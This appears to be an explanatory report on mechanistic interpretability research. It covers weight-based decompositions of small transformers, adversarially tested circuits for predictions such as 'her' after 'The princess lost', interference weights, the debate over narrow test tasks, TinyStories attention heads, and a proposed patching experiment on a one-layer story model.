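A few large terms do not prove that each direction is a feature, because activations in language models tend to cluster around certain directions. The study acknowledges that some singular vectors may reflect this clustering instead. The decomposition also analyses each head separately and covers only where the head attends. The previous-token query part in the four-layer model would appear as separate vectors in several heads, and a researcher would have to notice that they belong together.

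### "The princess lost her crown"

The parts of the four-layer model cover attention and MLP layers, so researchers can follow a prediction through both. After "The princess lost", the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586. To find the parts involved, Bushnaq and colleagues learned new importance values for this prediction alone, keeping as few parts as possible while *her* stayed likely. They then estimated how much each part directly affected the others and found two main paths leading to *her*.

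One path starts at *princess*, which two parts of the layer-0 MLP, one in each of its matrices, turn into something like a female attribute. Attention in layer 3 moves this attribute from *princess* to *lost*, where a part of the attention output matrix raises the score of *her*. Removing that part from the full model changes the top prediction to *his*. The part of the key matrix involved is important on almost every token, so the attribute seems to arrive through general previous-token attention rather than attention specific to nouns.

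The other path starts at *lost*. Parts of the layer-2 MLP detect that the token is a verb and make pronouns more likely, whatever their gender.

This example only partly fits the idea that attention heads move information and MLP neurons store it. The layer-0 MLP links *princess* to femaleness, the heads carry the result, and another MLP links verbs to pronouns. But the step from "female" to *her* is also a learned association, and here the attention output matrix supplies it. The embedding of *princess* may also already contain the female attribute, in which case the MLP only amplifies it. The decomposition does not cover the embeddings, so it cannot settle this. The MLP part that writes the attribute is not specific to women, since it is also active in some other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

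The number of parts in this account depends on how the researchers test it. They found a circuit of six parts when they required only that the chosen parts produce *her* with everything else removed. They needed 150 when they also required the chosen parts to still produce *her* with the other parts set to random and adversarial strengths.

| Treatment of all other parts | Probability of *her*, six-part circuit | Probability of *her*, 150-part circuit |
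|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Strengths set by adversarial search | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts match the two main paths almost exactly, and they still work when *lady* replaces *princess*. They predict *her* more confidently than the full model does, and by the usual standard of circuit research they would be an excellent explanation. But four steps of adversarial search are enough to break the prediction. The six parts are sufficient only when every part that favours other words is switched off. In the full model those parts are present, so something must suppress them.

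The six-part circuit also moves the attribute differently. It contains no query or key parts, so every attention score is zero and the heads in layer 3 attend equally to *The*, *princess* and *lost*. A third of the attention on *princess* is enough in a three-token text, but that share would shrink as the text grew. The circuit therefore gives the right answer without the QK circuits, which normally determine where the information comes from.

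The larger circuit is more faithful but still incomplete, since the adversarial search lowers the probability it gives *her* from 1.000 to 0.443. It also explains only what supports *her*. It was trained to give that word a high probability rather than to match the model's own 0.586, so it does not show why the full model gives a lower one. Bushnaq and colleagues trace the two main paths and do not try to explain the rest of the 150 parts.

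The results were similar for a second prompt, "The prince lost". The model predicts *his* with a probability of 0.512, and the robust circuit has 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. These shared parts include the path from *lost* but not the path for the female attribute. This prompt also has a six-part circuit, whose parts for *prince* are active in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six parts, the model predicted *his*. This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun by default unless there is evidence for a different one.

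### Closing a bracket

The sharing of credit is even clearer in a prompt from mathematics. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket *>* a probability of 0.547. The researchers removed different parts of the robust circuit from the full model:

| Parts removed | Probability of *>* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer-1 attention output at *v* | 0.015 |
| Layer-2 attention output at *v* | 0.02 |
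| The two most influential MLP parts | 0.046 |

The three losses add up to almost three times the original probability, so they cannot be shares of it. The two attention layers work partly in series. Layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to *v*, which helps trigger a query in layer 2 that attends back to the bracket and collects more detail. Without layer 2, the model still predicts a closing bracket of some kind. The two MLP parts then favour *>* over other closing symbols.

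Testing a circuit in isolation can be misleading. When the layer-1 attention output was removed from the circuit, rather than from the full model, and all parts outside the circuit were switched off, the probability of *>* stayed near 1.000, which would suggest that this attention has no effect. When the parts outside the circuit were instead set to adversarial strengths, the probability fell to 0.021.

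Removing a part of the weights also has the same problem as zero ablation. The prediction collapses when one part of the layer-3 attention output is removed, but probably only because that part keeps the residual stream at its usual size. Removing all the other layer-3 attention output parts in the circuit lowers the probability only to 0.498.

### Trouble in larger models

It is unclear whether the method works beyond small models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

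| Model | Matrix | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP input, layer 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP output, layer 13 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Attention output, layer 17 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Their alternative ties each part of a matrix to a sparse feature of the residual stream, so the part is on exactly when the feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output rather than the model's final predictions many layers later. In GPT-2 small, they decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices and found parts involved in processing the sentence about Mary and John. For example, removing one query part and one key part from a head in layer 8 greatly weakened the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name.

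Cao and colleagues tested a competitor to their own method, and did so on single matrices instead of whole models, so the low scores may partly reflect the set-up. Their method also drops the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. The princess example shows why this matters, since the six-part circuit was also easy to interpret. Parts that are easy to interpret and reproduce the output of one matrix could still give an incomplete account of the model.

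### Large weights that do nothing useful

The connections between units can be misleading even when the units are perfectly clear. The first section described a table with a cell for every pair of tokens, holding the effect of one on the score of the other. The model computes this table from much smaller matrices, so it cannot set each cell independently, and useful entries bring unwanted ones with them. Even the largest cells may therefore not reflect what the model has learned. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

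They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, four heads and a residual stream of width 256. They replaced its MLP neurons with transcoder features and calculated the direct connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that pass through the heads. This gave about 331 million connections, more than 100 per parameter.

In one example, the model has read *ACETYLCHOLINE* up to *IN* and correctly predicts *E*. Each token's score is the sum of three terms. The direct path term is highest for *Mrs*, the attention term for *ely* and the MLP term for *ATION*. But *E* scores fairly high in all three, so it has the highest total, and the prediction can't be attributed to any single component.

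The largest direct connection from *IN* to an output token is to *utions*, which never follows *IN* anywhere in the training data. To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove a connection, so it is negative for a harmful one. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the predictions, for better or worse:

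$$\tfrac12\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the connection adds to each token's score, and the variance weights the tokens by their probabilities $p$. If a connection adds 2 points to a single token with probability $p$, the variance is $4p(1-p)$. Half of this is 0.32 when the token's probability is 0.2, but only 0.00002 when it is 0.00001. The same connection can therefore have a large or negligible effect, depending on whether the other paths have already made the token very unlikely.

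The connection from *IN* to *utions* was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from *IN*. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moved *E* to second place, behind *T*, which follows *IN* more often. The largest connections from a feature for Chinese text were also among the most helpful, but across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful.

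In this model, attention and the direct path jointly control one MLP feature, which is active on newlines in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but the total input from position is roughly constant because the contributions through attention and the direct path almost cancel. Attention detects that the surrounding text is code and supplies similar input on newlines and other whitespace, while the direct path rules out the other whitespace by subtracting a large amount. Reading only one set of weights would therefore give a false description of the feature.

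Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters. From a sample, Turner and colleagues estimate that nearly half of all connections help at least slightly on average, but that about 2.4% of them, still 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness. The estimate doesn't account for the effect of removing many connections at once.

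Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would help more than a better way of ranking connections. A model might group tokens by language or part of speech, so that one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Some of the transcoder features in their study are polysemantic, and the four attention heads, which the study does not split, probably are too. No one has yet found units that give even this one-layer model few enough connections to read.

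## Narrow test tasks compared with the full range of text

Researchers often choose one task, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, and ask which heads and neurons matter for it, rather than trying to explain a whole model. Their findings describe those heads and neurons in general only if these components do the same thing on other text.

### A fixed task for 16 heads

Thaman and colleagues faced this problem with the one-layer TinyStories model. In a toy model, the experimenter decides what the heads have to do, but a story model learns many things at once. They proposed a fixed task, perhaps a skip-trigram, that would have given all 16 heads a known function. The task needed at least 17 possible next tokens, so that the heads could not simply handle one each, and the answers had to come from the heads rather than from what the MLP had memorised. It is also hard to decide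 what to count. In their addition model, there were more pairs of digits than heads, but only ten possible answers for each digit of the sum.

### Heads and neurons in small story models

Eldan and Li (2023) introduced these models in *TinyStories* and did an initial analysis of their internals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the training stories, using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

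Eldan and Li plotted where each head of a one-layer, 16-head model attended in a short story about Lucy and Tom, who look for a banana in the park. Several heads attended to the token a set distance back, and the distance differed from head to head. Other heads seemed to depend on meaning. In one, *the* and *a* attended to *banana*, in another to *park*, and in a third, most words attended to the characters' names. Eldan and Li suggest that the distance-based heads help produce words such as *the* and *and*, which depend on the last few words, while the others help produce nouns and names.

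These plots show where the heads attend, but not what effect the heads have. In the head that favoured *banana*, the word *the* in "the park" also attended to *banana*, yet the model correctly wrote *park*. Either other components outweighed this head, or it does something other than raise the score of the word it attends to. In a related model trained to follow instructions, at least two of the 16 heads attend mainly to the current token, so some heads in a story model could work as lookup tables.

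Eldan and Li also varied the number of heads in one-layer models with a width of 768. The loss was 1.58 with two heads, 1.56 with four and 1.54 with eight. If every attention pattern needed its own head, the two-head model should do much worse than the eight-head model. Its loss may be so close because one head can serve several patterns, or because the MLP and the direct path make up for the missing heads.

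For each neuron in a model with about a million parameters, they listed the tokens that activated it most across 20 stories. One neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, another to actions and a third to adjectives. The neuron with the largest activations seemed to detect the first mention of the main character. Two neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, had no apparent role.

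The comparison with GPT-2 XL is weak because both models processed the same children's stories, which gave any GPT-2 XL neuron for legal language or computer code nothing to respond to. The small model's neurons may also be less simple than they look, since a list of the strongest activations leaves out the weaker ones. In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. One neuron was the main direction for more than 400 learned features, although the autoencoder may have produced some of these by splitting broader features. In a model of the same kind, Thaman and colleagues compared the directions of 4,096 neurons and found groups of similar ones, which disappeared when they randomised the output weights, but they did not find out what the groups do.

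The models' answers to test prompts give indirect evidence about how they recall facts and track context. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters got some facts right but failed every prompt that required tracking the story. In one prompt, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack and reaches into the bag again. The model wrote that she took out the apple. An eight-layer model with a width of 64 got no facts right but stayed consistent with the context several times. Eldan and Li conclude that factual knowledge depends more on width and context-tracking more on depth. This comparison does not separate the role of neurons from that of heads, because a wider model has larger embeddings and attention matrices as well as a larger MLP, and a deeper model has more attention layers and more MLP layers.

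### The dispute over chosen text

Researchers disagree about how far an explanation of a model should depend on the text they study. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who devised the four-string example, is sceptical of attempts to understand a model without reference to its data. By his standard, we understand a weight only if we can state its role without looking at the other weights or the data. One-layer attention fails this standard in the four-string example because the purpose of an attention score depends on which other tokens compete for attention. He thinks researchers should accept and work with this dependence on data.

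Chris Olah of Anthropic, who helped to develop the skip-trigram description, agrees that data are useful, just as watching a computer program run helps someone reverse-engineer it. But he wants to know whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training data, where an explanation tied to one kind of text may fail. He worries far more about an explanation that holds only on narrow data than about a general one with gaps.

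Part of Olah's concern comes from an informal study he did in Anthropic's early days of how language models do arithmetic. Using only arithmetic expressions, he immediately found interesting patterns and began to form a partial explanation. When he returned to the full range of training text, the explanation no longer held. The components that had seemed to do arithmetic also did other things, which were often their main function. He suspects that superposition was the cause. The anecdote includes no measurements, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is.

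Olah also accepts that researchers need data to tell useful behaviour from accidents. Some of the skip-trigrams in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* looked like bugs, but the weights implement them in the same way as the useful ones, so only a comparison with real text can distinguish the two. He prefers to describe the mechanism in general first and then work out what it does on a particular kind of text.

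Shlegeris objected that the standard account of induction heads itself describes only what some heads do on text with repetitions, and that the same heads do other things elsewhere. He granted that induction applies to far more text than the task about Mary and John does. Olah replied that, based on an informal look at many random passages, most induction heads at least primarily do induction.

Olah also distinguished a component that has several functions from one that researchers have described badly. For example, a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers may turn out to respond to floppy ears on any dog. The neuron still has a single function, but the description was too narrow. A fixed task cannot reveal either problem. If every test picture shows a golden retriever or a cat, a retriever detector gives the same results as a floppy-ear detector or a retriever detector that also responds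 to French text.

The two sides agreed more about toy models. Another Redwood researcher doubted that studying a language model on a narrow set of prompts is much better than training a small model on those prompts alone. Olah said he might prefer the small model. Its training data contain only the task, so an explanation that covers the task covers everything the model learned to do. How much the small model reveals about language models remains an open question.

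### Models trained on a single task

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models, with a width of 8 and no MLP, only on a symbolic version of the sentence about Mary and John. Each sequence contains two names, then one of them again, then a marker. The model has to output the name that occurred only once. With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

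A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while a one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. If $A$ is the right answer and $B$ the repeated name, one head writes roughly $A + B$ and the other roughly $A - B$. Their sum is roughly $2A$, so the repeated name cancels out. The circuit researchers found in GPT-2 Small is much larger and uses several kinds of head across many layers.

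Even here, how the model works is less clear than the average attention patterns suggest. Adhikari reports that the head that writes $A - B$ attends to $A$ and to the second occurrence of $B$, but not to the first. In a one-layer model, however, the marker's attention score for a name depends only on that name and its position. The balance of attention between the first two names therefore can't depend on which one is repeated.

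The head might instead rank the six names and attend to the highest-ranked one present, choosing the later occurrence if that name appears twice. Averaged over all 60 sequences, this would put half of the attention on the third name and a quarter on each of the first two, close to what Adhikari found. On any single sequence, though, the head would attend to only one of $A$ and $B$. If this is right, averaging over only 60 sequences hid the mechanism.

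A model with two layers of one head each performed about as well, but its second head used information that the first had gathered. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%. Two heads side by side, two heads in sequence, and the larger circuit in GPT-2 Small can therefore all solve the same task. A clean circuit in a task-trained model shows one way to do the task, but a language model may do it differently.

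The task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the hackathon team needed, because it includes memorised associations as well as copying. Each prompt starts with a cue, followed by six random tokens and then a repeat of one of them. Under one cue, the model has to output the token that followed the repeated token's first occurrence. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the context and output a fixed partner of the repeated token, memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue therefore have different answers.

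They trained ten models with four layers and a width of 128, and seven learned both rules. They then replaced the outputs of either the attention heads or the MLPs in the last three layers with their averages. These are the results for one model:

| Outputs replaced by averages | Accuracy on copying | Accuracy on memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention heads | 0.00 | 1.00 |
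| MLPs | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Six of the seven models showed this clean separation. In the seventh, the memorised rule also depended on attention, even though its architecture and task were the same. The test leaves the first layer intact. In the normal model, only attention can carry the cue to the last position, where the model must apply one of the two rules, so even recall from memory depends on some attention. The test requires this cue, but ordinary text has no token that marks whether the next word calls for copying or for memory.

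### Circuits from narrow tasks in language models

In language models, a researcher has to infer the mechanism from the circuit that a search method finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how reliable such inferences are in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. A search procedure removed connections between components one by one and kept those that mattered most.

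The differences between the circuits for common and rare tokens came mostly from the search, not from separate mechanisms. In the largest model, two such circuits shared only about 37% of their combined connections. But connections found for only one frequency group helped on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. Repeating the search with new tokens from the same group also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three repetitions. In the models trained on two rules, by contrast, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

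Changing the task was more informative. Pythia-160M continued a repeated sequence with 98.7% accuracy. When the researchers made the token before the sequence the right answer, accuracy fell to 0%, and in 94% of cases the model predicted the token after the sequence instead. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the model was still using its usual rule.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition and the sentence about Mary and John. For each task, they estimated the importance of every head and every MLP layer on 1,000 prompts, and counted a component as part of the circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of them. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero.

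With one method of estimating importance, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped because they contained many of the same MLP layers. The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared about 23% of their combined components, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

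Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific but inconsistent. The neurons that recurred from prompt to prompt made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost" is another explanation that worked only under its test conditions.

The one-layer story model is an extreme case of this overlap because every task shares its single MLP layer. Removing that layer would probably damage most predictions, whether or not they depend on a memorised association.

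### Known heads in ordinary text

Researchers can also start from a head with a known role and look at what else it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model much larger than the story models. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count.

Earlier work identified a head that helps the model compute the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the same head also joins numbers and words that the tokeniser has split. It attends from *776* to *1* in *1776*, and from *ability* to *interpret* in *interpretability*. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, with few examples outside them, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic.

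The description of the three behaviours, which seemed to cover all years from 1000 to 1999, was still incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had not noticed this limit in the examples they had looked at.

A second head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most contained one. Its OV circuit always copied something stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use that content. It also seemed to do this in dialogue and when the model had to label a text's sentiment. The features that marked content as relevant were almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and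 colleagues think this head probably has a single broad function, like the neuron for floppy ears, but they lack a description precise enough to test.

A third head seemed to respond to places that do not belong together. The researchers built 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of these sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance, the head attended from the country name most strongly to the foreign city. The weights were consistent with this behaviour, since a country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to those of other cities.

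In ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. Some passages that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned only places from the same region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from *Ivory*, in "Ivory Coast", to the word *a*, where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", this attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The rule did apply to this passage, even though this could not be seen from the tokens. The 98% figure measures how often the rule holds on sentences built to test it, not how much of the head's activity the rule explains.

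A one-layer model has no earlier heads that could write hidden information at a token, so this last complication does not arise. The 16-head story model is therefore better suited to trying a fixed task.

### Holding the current token fixed

A workable test for the 16-head model could start with a short story: "Lucy had a banana. Tom came to the park. Lucy dropped the". The experimenter replaces only *banana* with other nouns, such as *ball* or *kite*, to make 17 versions in total. Each noun should be a single token, so that no other word changes position.

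When every version of a prompt ends in *the*, any difference between a one-layer model's final scores must come from the attention heads. The embedding of *the* is the same in every version, so neither the direct path nor neurons that respond only to *the* can explain the difference. Keeping the words just before *the* fixed also helps. Chen and colleagues note that heads that attend by position can bring in earlier tokens, so the model may also have memorised associations with short phrases such as "dropped the".

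Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used a similar design for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, with *the* as the current token at a fixed position. For six heads that spread their attention widely, the softmax denominator hardly changed within a given kind of text, so their combined output was close to a weighted sum over the earlier tokens. Gibson could then use the weights and one sample text to estimate how much each earlier token adds to each neuron's input. The estimates for one neuron were high for *colour*, *London* and *BBC*, and low for *color* and *Texas*, so the neuron appears to distinguish British from American text.

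Changing one noun would hardly affect a neuron that depends on small contributions from many words. The 17 stories can therefore show specific links between words but may miss the effect of broader context.

The experimenter should record which tokens' scores rise, instead of grading the model against a right answer. The one-layer model was wrong to have Alice take out the apple again, but its mistake may come from a simple rule of repeating an object the story has mentioned. The prompts should also make it possible to distinguish copying from memory. A general copying rule is enough to explain why *banana* raises the score of *banana*, but if *keep* raises the score of *mind*, the weights must store that pairing somewhere.

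### Comparing with a current-token baseline

Some nouns are likely after "dropped the" in any story. To remove this effect, let $s_y(e)$ be the score of next token $y$ when the earlier word is $e$, and subtract the average over all 17 versions:

$$\Delta_y(e) = s_y(e) - \frac{1}{17}\sum_{e'} s_y(e')$$

Suppose that *ball* scores 6 when the story mentions a ball and 5 on average, while *banana* scores 4 when the story mentions a banana and 2 on average. The score is above its average by 1 for *ball* and by 2 for *banana*, so the earlier word matters more for *banana*, even though *ball* has the higher raw score.

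The baseline does not fully remove what the heads have memorised about the current token, because attention weights add up to one. Suppose that a head raises the score of *dog* by 2 points when it attends fully to *the*. In most versions, it puts 80% of its attention there and so adds 1.6 points. If *kite* reduces this to 30%, the head adds only 0.6 points, and the score of *dog* falls by 1 point even though the head has learned no link between *kite* and *dog*. The lookup and cancellation algorithm relies on the same kind of competition. To detect this competition, the experimenter has to record each head's attention to every position and multiply it by what the OV circuit writes from there.

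### Separating the two paths from the heads

The heads' output reaches the scores directly and through the MLP. Let $h(e)$ be the combined output of the heads at the last position, $x$ the vector of the current token, and $M$ the function that the MLP computes. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, the change in the scores from one earlier word to another is

$$W_U\left[h(e) - h(e')\right] \;+\; W_U\left[M(x + h(e)) - M(x + h(e'))\right]$$

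The first part is the direct path and the second is the path through the MLP. An experimenter can measure each with patching, by sending the heads' output from one story to the unembedding and their output from another story to the MLP. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Story that supplies the direct path | Story that supplies the MLP's input | Score of *banana* |
|---|---|---|
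| *ball* | *ball* | 1.0 |
| *banana* | *ball* | 2.5 |
| *ball* | *banana* | 2.0 |
| *banana* | *banana* | 3.5 |

The direct path adds 1.5 points and the path through the MLP adds 1, for a total difference of 2.5 points. The two effects always add up to the total because neither path feeds into the other. Removing heads and neurons in turn can count the same points twice.

This step solves part of the hackathon problem by separating the heads' direct effect from everything that passes through the MLP neurons. It does not separate computation from memory, because either path can depend on a pairing stored in an OV circuit. The experimenter also needs to choose a convention to divide the MLP's effect among the 16 heads, because the neurons are nonlinear.

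The two-rule models would be a useful test of the method, because ablation has already shown which components each rule depends on. Their extra layers would require more patching, since the output of one MLP can reach heads in later layers.

### Why 17 outcomes would not settle the matter

Even if all 17 nouns led to different predictions and the direct path accounted for every one of them, this would not show attention superposition. The 16 heads would distinguish 17 next tokens, but a single copying head could also distinguish all 17. The model's width of 1,024 is divided among 16 heads, so each head is 64 dimensions wide and its OV circuit can write in 64 independent directions, which is more than enough for 17 nouns.

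Luger and colleagues make the same point about heads with unrelated functions. A head can write the results of different functions in different directions, so later components can distinguish them without input from another head. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several functions, the outputs of other neurons are needed to distinguish them. Polysemanticity is therefore a sign of superposition in neurons, but not necessarily in heads.

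A stricter test would use skip-trigrams that one OV circuit cannot combine, but two heads can handle many of these by lookup and cancellation. The number of attention patterns the model needs at the same time matters more. In any one text, each direct effect of the heads follows some weighted sum of the same 16 attention patterns. If a good prediction needed 17 patterns at once, none of them a weighted sum of the others, the heads could not produce them all exactly. Some information would have to follow the wrong pattern, causing the interference expected under superposition. Testing 17 separate stories does not create this need, since each story may require only one pattern.

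A small number of outcomes would not rule out superposition, because the features used in the task may share heads with features that appear only in other stories. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attentional features are spread across several heads, but they have no confirmed example in a real large language model.

### Checking the result on ordinary stories

The last step is to test any rule found this way on stories not written for the test. Suppose the rule is that one head copies the object mentioned most recently. The experimenter would take random passages that end in *the* and measure how often the rule predicts the head's effect where it applies, and how much of the head's total output occurs in those passages. If the rule is right 90% of the time but covers only 20% of the output, it describes a real part of what the head does but leaves most of the head's output unexplained.

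The sample should include weak activations as well as the strongest ones, because the strongest may all belong to one function. The experimenter can also change several words at once, which would add the broader context missing from the 17 short stories. These checks would reveal the mistake in Olah's study of arithmetic, where the components mostly did something other than arithmetic.

They do not specify which texts count as ordinary. TinyStories is a narrow collection of text. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* (2025) describes simple stories designed to vary more in syntax and content, and reports that models trained on them are easier to interpret than models trained on TinyStories. A head that seems to track toys and food in one collection might turn out to track any concrete object when tested on another.

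For a model trained only on TinyStories, a rule that holds across the whole collection would give Shlegeris the account he asks for, one that explains the model in relation to its data. Olah's concern would remain until someone tested the rule on text unlike the stories, such as computer code or scrambled sentences. The model will often be wrong on such text, so the rule would have to predict its mistakes, as the usual copying rule did for Pythia-160M when the right answer moved to the other end of the sequence.
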